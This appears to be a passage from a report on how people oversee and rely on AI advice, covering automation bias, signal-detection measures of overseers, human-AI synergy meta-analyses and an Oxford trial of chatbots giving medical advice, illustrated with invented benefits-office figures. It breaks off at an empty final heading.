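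Even with a perfect machine, readers would miss 16.6% of cancers, because that is how often they miss cancers the machine has correctly marked. Only better reading can lower that rate. With these numbers, training that cut readers' misses on easy cancers by three percentage points, whether or not the machine marked them, would prevent more missed cancers than a perfect machine would.

Covariance also matters in this model, but here it is between the machine's miss rate and t. An analyst who knew only the averages would multiply the machine's average miss rate by the average t (0.104 × 0.086), add the readers' 16.6%, and predict that the system misses 17.5% of cancers. The remaining 1.4 points are the covariance, which arises because the machine fails most often on the cancers where its failure matters most.

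### False accusations in the benefits office

The same formula works for accusing the innocent. Take a third invented office, which falls between the careful and hurried ones. Its model wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, and its caseworkers uphold 40% of these flags. They also accuse 0.5% of honest claimants whom the model did not flag. The probability that an honest claimant is accused is therefore:

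0.005 + 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.005) = 0.025, or about 2.5%

With 9,800 honest claims a month, about 243 people, or 2.5%, face a false accusation. That share would fall to about 1.5% if either the supplier cut the model's rate of wrong flags from 5% to 2.5%, or the office gave caseworkers enough time that they upheld only 20% of wrong flags. A test of the model alone would detect only the supplier's improvement.

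In the earlier example of two offices, the hurried office stops about 90% of the honest payments that the model flags. If it bought the improved model and changed nothing else, it would still wrongly stop about 2.2% of honest payments, more than twice the careful office's rate with the old model.

Reducing deference may also lead caseworkers to dismiss correct flags. Missed fraud needs a separate calculation, with its own values for how often the model fails and how staff respond. The careful office misses 36% of fraudulent claims and the hurried one 25%. Strigini and colleagues used the same equations for both kinds of error but left the trade-off between them to later work.

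The averages can also hide which claimants are wrongly accused. Suppose that 10% of the third office's honest claimants have irregular earnings. The model wrongly flags 23% of them, against 3% of the rest, and caseworkers uphold 64% of their wrong flags, against 20% for the rest. The office still accuses about 2.5% of honest claimants overall, but it accuses about 15% of those with irregular earnings and only 1.1% of the others. If a recession doubled the share with irregular earnings, the overall rate would rise to 3.9%, even if the model and the staff's diligence stayed the same.

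### Does the machine mislead people, or do both find the same cases hard?

A large t can arise because the same cases are hard for both the person and the machine, even if the machine's mistakes don't mislead the person. In the British mammogram trial, readers who had the software's marks missed 59.4% of the cancers that the software got wrong and 12.4% of those it got right, so t was 0.47. Without the marks, the same readers had missed 57.1% and 14.0% of these cancers, a gap of 0.43. Most of t in that trial therefore came from cancers that were hard for both the readers and the software.

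Strigini and colleagues warned of this possibility, which weakens the predictions in their example. If the t of 0.50 for difficult cancers came mostly from shared difficulty, a better machine would mark cancers that readers still failed to recognise, and the drop would be smaller than the predicted one from 18.9% to 17.1%. Analysts can reduce the problem by dividing cases into narrower classes, but they may not have enough data or know which features make a case hard.

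Other experiments suggest that machines do mislead people. Alberdi and colleagues assembled a new set of mammograms with many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers saw them with the software's marks, and 19 similar readers saw them without. Where the software had marked nothing, readers who used it missed 67% of the cancers, compared with 46% for those who did not. Some readers seem to have taken the absence of marks as reassurance, contrary to the software's instructions.

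The effect can be much larger when the machine suggests a verdict. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists received suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The least experienced rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, so t was about 0.60, compared with about 0.37 for the most experienced. Because the experimenters were simulating the AI, shared difficulty is a less likely explanation than in the British trial.

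### The 2013 reanalysis of the mammogram trial

The British trial originally found that the software had no significant effect on readers' average performance. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data to see whether the software had helped some readers and hindered others.

They measured the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without the software. They measured each reader's discriminating ability, also without the software, as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled. A reader who recalled women at random would score about 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. From these two measures, they estimated each reader's chance of recalling each cancer with and without the marks.

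The software raised the sensitivity (the share of cancers recalled) of the 44 less discriminating readers by 0.016 on the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028). It lowered the sensitivity of the six most discriminating readers by 0.145 on the 15 difficult cancers (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.257). Without the software, these six had recalled about 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers about 29%, so the loss erased their advantage.

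The second result rests on about 90 decisions by six people. Povyakalo and colleagues drew the boundaries between groups after looking at the data, and they called the analysis exploratory. The six were classed as the best readers because of their unaided readings, and some of that performance may have been luck that would not have lasted into another session. The researchers thought this did not significantly affect their results, because readers' discriminating ability and sensitivity were not significantly correlated. But the p-value was 0.08, which does not rule out such an effect.

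It is more certain that an average can hide gains and losses. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a later study of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, found that AI also helped some and hindered others. Years of experience, specialism and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit. This does not contradict the 2013 analysis, which sorted readers by measured skill, but it means that a manager cannot protect the best staff simply by exempting the most senior from using AI.

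### People change when the machine changes

The calculations so far have held the human probabilities fixed while the machine improved. Strigini and colleagues thought this was reasonable for small changes but not for large ones, since readers might become less attentive as they came to depend on a better machine. In their example, reducing the machine's misses on difficult cancers tenfold brought the system's misses down from 18.9% to 17.1%. If readers then relaxed and missed two percentage points more of the easy cancers, almost all the gain would disappear.

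They also said this might not happen because cancers are rare in screening and the software seldom misses one. Readers may therefore not see enough misses to notice that it has improved. Benefits caseworkers, by contrast, handle wrong flags every day.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker with limited capacity who decides how much effort to put into each project. More effort makes a project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability accurately, a more capable AI always improves total output. If the worker overrates the AI, they cut their effort too far, and over some range a more capable AI reduces total output. A worker who underrates the AI still gains from improvements, but more slowly. The model shows that a more capable AI could produce a worse service, but not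 how often this happens.

Shi and colleagues provide some evidence from current AI. When people saw the model's three leading answers with reasons for each, their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions the model got wrong on its own, and rose by 7.3 points on the other questions. In terms of the 2003 model, t rose from about 0.40 to 0.63. The researchers had no record of assigning participants to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

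A machine can also change the cases that people see. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that when software sorts mammograms by risk, some readers get a batch with far more cancers than usual, which may unconsciously shift their threshold for recalling a woman. The demand profile and the human error rates would then change together.

Strigini and colleagues defended their model by arguing that realistic trials of the whole system may be infeasible, and that the model lets analysts use whatever is already known about how people respond to machines. An office can at least use it to work out which numbers to collect. The benefits office would need to measure how often caseworkers uphold wrong flags, separately for easy and hard claims, and measure it again once staff had got used to each new version of the AI model.

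## How people rely on machine advice

A caseworker can rely on the model too much, by upholding a wrong flag, or too little, by overriding a correct one. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, described both mistakes in cockpits, on ships and in factories long before public offices used AI.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on a machine "misuse" and the neglect of a useful one "disuse". Misuse can lead people to monitor a machine poorly or to make biased decisions. They used "abuse" for automating a task without proper regard for the people who do it. A manager who bought the benefits model and then cut caseworkers' time for reading files would be abusing automation in this sense, and would share the blame for any misuse by the caseworkers.

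Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, traced both over-reliance and under-reliance on machines to poorly calibrated trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted their navigation system too much. They failed to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little and rejected ones that could have helped them.

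Lee and See also asked how finely trust varies. Trust has poor resolution if people trust a model that is right 60% of the time nearly as much as one that is right 95% of the time. It has poor specificity if people trust a machine equally in every situation. In the third invented office, the model wrongly flagged 23% of honest claimants with irregular earnings and 3% of other honest claimants. A caseworker whose trust matched the model's average performance would trust it too much on claims with irregular earnings and too little on the rest.

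### Automation bias

Automation bias includes both accepting a machine's output without adequate checking and missing what the machine missed. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reviews the early evidence, much of it from simulated flight. In one set of experiments, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues told participants that an automated aid was imperfect but that all the other instruments were completely reliable. Many participants still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. People with an imperfect aid were more likely to make errors than people without one.

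Skitka's group distinguished errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. A caseworker who stops an honest claimant's payment because a model flagged the claim makes an error of commission. A caseworker who pays a fraudulent claim because the model did not flag it makes an error of omission. The office is less likely to discover the error of omission because nobody has a reason to reopen the file.

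Managers often attribute such errors to complacency and respond with training. Alberdi and colleagues think that words like "complacency" and "over-reliance" can misdescribe the cause. In the British mammogram trial, they found automation bias even among readers who said they mistrusted the software.

They suggest three ways an alerting tool can make people miss more. People may search less of the material. They may give the tool's prompts more weight than its designers intended, for example by dropping a recall they had already decided on because the software marked nothing. Or they may demand stronger evidence before acting without a prompt, so that someone who would once have recalled a patient over a doubtful mammogram now waits to see whether the software marks it.

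A tool can affect people's decisions even when they have little trust in it. A reader may search less because false prompts take time to examine, and may dismiss a correct prompt that appears among obviously false ones. When other evidence is poor, people may rely on a tool they distrust.

Some reliance that leads to errors is rational. In the benefits office, the model leaves 9,350 claims unflagged each month, of which 40 are fraudulent. Caseworkers would have to read about 234 unflagged files to find one fraud, so sensible caseworkers with other work would stop looking. They would miss all 40 frauds, although the odds roughly justify their reliance on the model.

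The cause of an error matters because it determines the remedy. A manager who suspects complacency might make staff record a provisional decision before they see the flag. This may achieve nothing if staff are in fact demanding stronger evidence before they act, and it may make things worse if they are short of time. Alberdi and colleagues call their three mechanisms conjectures and their list incomplete, so an office would have to observe its own staff to learn which ones apply. But their warning against inferring an attitude from an error holds even if the list is wrong. Some causes lie with the employer, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes in discussing the EU law that now mentions automation bias.

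### Measuring trust and measuring reliance

Since people can rely on a tool they distrust, researchers need separate measures of attitude and behaviour. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes three kinds of measure: questionnaires, observations of behaviour, and physiological readings such as brain activity. Questionnaires are inexpensive, and Alberdi and colleagues cite studies in which people's stated trust predicted how often they used a tool. But how much someone says they trust a tool in general cannot show whether they follow it when they should.

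The US defence department has found it hard to write a good questionnaire on trust in AI. In 2023 it established the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people interact with them. For the centre, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top war game to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots (*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025). Existing questionnaires drew mainly on civilians, so the team worked with military experts to write new questions, in which soldiers could say whether they would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire.

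The team then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. One group concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another its dangers, and another how it compared with a soldier. A fourth made little sense, because it contained positive questions about trust that ran opposite to the expected direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust" and partly blamed confusing questions. The answers came from only 67 soldiers across three events, which is few for this method.

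The team also recorded soldiers' actions with body cameras, audio recorders and tripod cameras. At the live firing, three groups each used a drone, with varying success. Comparing the groups' trust could show whether trust follows performance, as calibration requires, but the exercise ended when all three drones broke. The 2025 paper reports no results from this comparison or the recordings. By then, CaTE's Army work had therefore produced methods and a flawed questionnaire, but no evidence on how well calibrated soldiers' trust is.

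Reliance is easier to measure when the correct answers are known, because a tester can count how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. In the invented offices, careful caseworkers accept 80% of correct flags and 20% of wrong ones, while hurried caseworkers accept 94% and 90%. The gap between an office's two rates shows how well its staff tell correct advice from wrong advice.

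A tester can also measure how often people switch to the machine's advice, by having them decide alone, showing them the advice and letting them decide again. Suppose a caseworker is wrong at first on 40 claims where the advice is right, and switches on 30 of them. On another 20 claims the caseworker is right at first and the advice is wrong, and the caseworker switches on 12. Switching corrected 30 decisions and made 12 wrong, but the overall switching rate of 70% doesn't separate the two. Having people decide first may change how they treat the advice, so the results may not apply to an office where staff see the advice before the file.

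### The overseer as a detector

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well observers pick out faint signals, describes reliance more exactly. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The signal is an error in the AI's output. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs the overseer rejects.

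Two numbers then describe the overseer. Sensitivity, or d′, is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. An overseer who rejects wrong and right outputs equally often has a d′ of 0. The other number is the decision threshold, c, which reflects how much evidence of an error the overseer needs before rejecting an output:

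c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Overseers with a high c seldom reject anything. Applied to the two benefits offices, where the signal is a wrong flag, the formulas give these results:

| | Careful office | Hurried office | Hurried office with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags that staff override | 80% | 10% | 55% |
| Correct flags that staff override | 20% | 6% | 45% |
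| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Threshold (c) | 0 | 1.40 | 0 |
| Honest claims stopped each month | 98 | 440 | 219 |
| Fraudulent claims stopped each month | 128 | 150 | 88 |

The hurried staff are reluctant to override flags, and they can barely tell wrong flags from correct ones. The last column shows the result if a manager persuaded them to be as sceptical as the careful staff without giving them more evidence. They would stop half as many honest payments but catch much less fraud. To match the careful office, they would need to see the evidence in the files. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection, and it lists access to timely cues and the ability to notice them as preconditions for success.

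Even a sensitive overseer can do harm when errors are rare. Suppose that 1% of a system's outputs are wrong, and that an overseer catches 80% of these and wrongly rejects 10% of the rest, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. Out of 10,000 outputs:

1. 100 are wrong, and the overseer rejects 80 of them.
2. 9,900 are right, and the overseer rejects 990 of them.
3. Of the 1,070 rejections, 80 are justified, or about 7.5%.
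4. If each output is a yes/no decision and the overseer reverses every output they reject, 20 wrong decisions remain and 990 right ones become wrong. Errors rise from 100 to 1,010, or from 1% to about 10%.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, defines effective oversight as having "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". The overseer in this example catches most of the errors and still fails that test. The result depends heavily on how often the system is wrong:

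| Outputs wrong before oversight | Share of rejections that are justified | Decisions wrong after oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 12% |
| 10% | 47% | 11% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 10.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 10.0% |

With these detection rates, the overseer reduces errors only if more than one output in nine is wrong. Rejecting less often would help only slightly. At the same d′, the threshold that minimises total errors would lead the overseer to reject about 14% of wrong outputs and almost no right ones, reducing total errors from 100 to about 93. To catch 80% of errors and still reduce the total, the overseer would have to wrongly reject fewer than 0.8% of right outputs, which requires a d′ above 3.2.

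The calculation counts all errors equally, but in practice some are worse than others. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) gives the theory's usual rule, in which the best threshold depends on how good or bad each outcome is. The overseer in the example does more good than harm if a missed error is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless reversal. The office could also send each rejection to a colleague. If the colleague always decided correctly, only 20 errors would remain, but this would require 1,070 extra reviews.

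All of this assumes that someone can tell which outputs are wrong. Langer and colleagues argue that the theory also applies to unfair outputs, but only once someone has chosen a standard of fairness.

### Experiments on public decisions

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In their Dutch experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence and was attributed to either an algorithm or an expert. The first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, found no automation bias. In the second, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This effect, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective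 adherence, was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The evidence that people follow advice selectively is therefore stronger for the general public than for these officials. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' reliance on an algorithm had led to discrimination. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the danger.

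Police officers may be more selective. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Dutch officers who used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition. This offers some protection against bad advice, but a fair system may therefore do little to correct a prejudiced officer.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, began with 528 members of the public, who did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay money lent to them. The researchers trained models to predict how well each person did. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of these people as job applicants or borrowers, and earned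 more if they chose well. About a third decided alone, about a third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair AI no more often than the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans. Participants who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those advised by the fair AI still favoured Germans but showed no preference for women. Those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

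These shifts happened even though participants did not follow either AI closely. When an AI gave one applicant a much better grade than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so participants may have discounted advice of any kind. Either way, frequent overrides did not protect applicants from a discriminatory system, so a high override rate does not prove that an office's oversight works.

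The experiment involved small sums and simple profiles, and real recruiters know more about the people they choose than the participants did. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab concluded from the study, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), that checks by individuals are not enough and that organisations should continuously monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

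### What explanations, training and forced reflection have achieved

A common proposal is to explain the AI's advice so that people can see when it is wrong. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this with 290 people, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, while others received recommendations, with or without explanations, from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time.

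Accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Their threshold, c, was 0.19 lower than that of people without AI, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. The explanation did not prevent the shift and may have increased it. The same shift in a search for suspects would mean fewer missed culprits and more false accusations, which a comparison of accuracy would not reveal.

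A lower threshold for agreeing with advice can be reasonable, because someone who knows that the advice is usually right should need less evidence to agree with it and more to disagree. But that person should also become more accurate, and Benk and Miller's participants did not. Explanations had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the model's reasons did much worse on the questions the model got wrong.

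Training has a mixed record too. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports inconsistent benefits from training overseers and from showing them confidence scores. In Benk and Miller's experiment, everyone practised with feedback, and every group became more sensitive. Over the same period, people who received recommendations, with or without explanations, lowered their thresholds further. Participants who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their thresholds were no different. The participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of word puzzles, so trained professionals might behave differently.

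Forcing people to think before they accept an answer has shown more promise. Benk and Miller gave one group tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The group's threshold did not differ significantly from that of people without AI, and its sensitivity improved the most. However, its members took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received a recommendation. At that rate, an office would need about two-thirds more staff time, and the decisions were no more accurate on average.

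In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, a 2023 model that was right on 75% of them. Half the participants first had to read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions that the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Asking staff to check an answer may therefore only make them more confident in it.

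Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results about people checking AI. They concluded that participants probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4.

People who are told to check all of a machine's output still need a good way to check it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to review an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops collected opinions from only about a dozen people, so an office adopting this approach would still have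 to measure whether it catches more errors.

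## Comparing the person, the model and the two together

An office with a workable way for staff to check a model's output still needs to know whether the checking improves its decisions. It might do better without the model or without the check. Testers can find out by scoring the person alone, the model alone, and the two together on the same cases.

### The three-arm design

Testers need results from the person alone to tell whether the model helped, and from the model alone to tell whether the person did. All three arrangements, or arms, need the same cases, since otherwise one arm could score higher because its cases were easier. People may remember a case they have already judged, so testers can randomly assign each person to work either alone or with the model, or leave a long gap between sessions.

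Augmentation means that the person and the model together do better than the person alone, and synergy means that they do better than either does alone. If a person is right 70% of the time, a model 90% and the pair 80%, there is augmentation but no synergy.

A pair that chooses between the person's answer and the model's can do better than either alone only if the two err on different cases. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, someone who always picked the right answer when either the people or the model had found it would have made over a third fewer errors than the model.

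The mix of cases can change which arm wins. Suppose the careful benefits office runs the test. "Model alone" means that it stops every payment the model flags. Caseworkers without the model stop 60% of fraudulent claims and 3% of honest ones, which are new invented figures, and the other figures are the same as before. If staff behave the same way whatever the mix, the results are:

| Share of decisions that are correct | Test in which half the claims are fraudulent | Real mix, with 2% fraudulent |
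|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 78.5% | 96.3% |
| Model alone | 87.5% | 94.7% |
| Caseworkers with the model | 81.5% | 98.3% |
| Augmentation (percentage points) | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| Synergy (percentage points) | −6.0 | +2.0 |

The model does best on the test because it catches the most fraud, but the person and model together do better in the real office because they accuse far fewer honest people, who make up nearly all the claimants. Testers often add extra cases of fraud or disease to a test to have enough to study, so they need to reweight the results before drawing a conclusion about the service.

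Experiments report performance in different units, such as percentages, minutes or marks for quality. To compare them, researchers divide each difference by the spread of the scores. One version of this is Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison arm) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects an upward bias in small samples. Suppose 20 caseworkers using a model judge an average of 75 claims in 100 correctly, 20 others working without it average 70, and the standard deviation is 10 in both groups. J is then 0.98 and g is 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.49 means the average assisted caseworker does better than about 69% of the unassisted ones.

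### Two meta-analyses

In a meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes (g) from 420 papers on experiments that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. On average, people using AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people using AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

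The same researchers had published a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes in 2024, when most experiments used older kinds of AI. The two meta-analyses share hardly any studies.

| Meta-analysis | AI in the experiments | Pair against person alone (g) | Pair against the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Mostly not generative | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| October 2026 | Generative | 0.53 | −0.35 |

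The 2026 confidence interval for synergy includes the 2024 figure, and the two intervals for augmentation overlap, so these results don't show that people and AI work together less well than they used to. Despite a change of technology, AI still helps people, but the pair still usually performs worse than the better of the two alone.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so the rest could not have revealed that shortfall. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those 54 may differ from the others. The definition of synergy also counts slightly against the pair. If the person and the model are equally good, one of them will still score higher by luck, and the pair has to beat that higher score.

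The experiments behind these averages had very different results. I², which estimates how much of the variation among results comes from real differences rather than chance, was 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, put it at 97.7% for the 2024 analysis. With so much variation, an average of −0.35 is a poor prediction for any particular office. But the negative average for synergy is not only due to a few outliers, since g was still −0.20 after Vaccaro and colleagues removed the eight outlying experiments.

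Another weakness in the estimate of augmentation is that smaller experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when researchers do not publish small experiments with disappointing results. A standard check found no sign of missing studies, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not think it rules them out.

### When pairs do better

Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for moderators, features of an experiment that go with better or worse results. The strongest predictor of augmentation was whether the AI alone beat the person alone. Pairs beat unaided people by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. The AI's lead was concentrated in decision-making tasks, while people and AI were more evenly matched at creating things.

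Medical students plausibly have much to gain from AI assistance. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of the top diagnoses from students with a language model were correct, compared with 32.4% from students without one. Qualified doctors gained less in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, where an AI assistant raised their adjusted accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%. Both results compare people with and without AI, so neither shows whether the AI would have done better alone.

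Augmentation and synergy were also greater when the person and the AI divided the work. Explanations from the AI were associated with greater augmentation. This is compatible with Benk and Miller's finding that explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI without making them more accurate, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in further ways. People recruited online for small paid tasks gained less than other participants, so experiments that rely on them may understate what an office's own staff would gain.

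Vaccaro and colleagues treat these moderator findings as ideas to test in new experiments. They tested each moderator separately, although many occur together, and did not correct for the number of tests. A manager who relies on the findings to divide work between caseworkers and a model is therefore making a reasonable guess.

### A review carried out by AI

AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 review. They collected 15,495 records, judged from titles and abstracts that 2,403 were worth reading, accepted 420 papers and extracted their numbers. The system repeats the process on a schedule, so its estimates will change as new studies appear.

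This makes it possible to keep up with a fast-growing literature, but if an agent misses a study or misreads a design, the error carries through to every later step. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had a second agent, built on a model from a different company, check random samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. However, finding no errors in a sample of 30 is consistent with errors in up to about 10% of all the papers. Vaccaro and colleagues also acknowledge that models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

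The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review is slow, so many of the experiments probably tested models that were out of date by October 2026.

### The Oxford trial of medical advice

The gap between a model's ability and its users' results was unusually wide in a trial led by the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked them to imagine falling ill at home. LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

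Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions each scenario might involve.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they had considered, until each group had given 600 responses. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and asked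 it the same questions directly.

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of up to about 48%. People were therefore worse at identifying conditions with the models than with an ordinary search.

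### Where the information went missing

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see whether the models had mentioned a relevant condition. This makes it possible to follow the right answer from the model to the participant:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Participant named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
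| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The figures drop between the first two columns largely because participants did not tell the models enough. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

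The models also made mistakes with the information they had. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. Another recommended that someone in Britain call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In the most serious example, two participants described the symptoms of bleeding on the brain in similar words. GPT-4o recommended emergency care to one and lying down in a dark room to the other. Only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would be expected to ask about that, so the other participant and the model both contributed to the wrong advice.

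Participants also left out relevant conditions that the models had suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. When asked to justify their choices, one participant said the AI had seemed "pretty confident".

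Some of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed matched the doctors' list, so a model that listed many conditions had a better chance than a participant who listed one. The researchers also added the tests of the models alone after registering the trial plan. Neither point explains why people with a model did worse than the control group, whose answers were scored the same way.

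The scenarios were imaginary and involved common conditions. People who are actually ill might describe their symptoms more fully or consider the advice more carefully, or they might be too frightened to do either. Ethan Goh, who leads an AI research network at Stanford University, raised a similar caution about imaginary cases in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*.

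### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers might hope to predict such failures without recruiting 1,298 people. Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper methods, and neither worked.

They first tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed. But in several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Across scenarios, the exam scores were largely unrelated to how well users did.

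The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They were also far too uniform, with all ten choosing the right course of action or all ten choosing wrongly in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The simulated results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard when choosing a course of action, and did not predict which they would find hard when naming conditions.

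Simulated users have improved since. *KnowSim* (2026) describes one that tracks what a user knows and updates this during the conversation. It matched the direction of human rankings 73–74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. A developer could use such a tool to discard weak designs early, but it would be wrong too often to decide whether a service is safe to launch. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Adam Mahdi, an Oxford researcher on the trial, compares testing with real users to the clinical trials that new medicines require.

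### What newer models change

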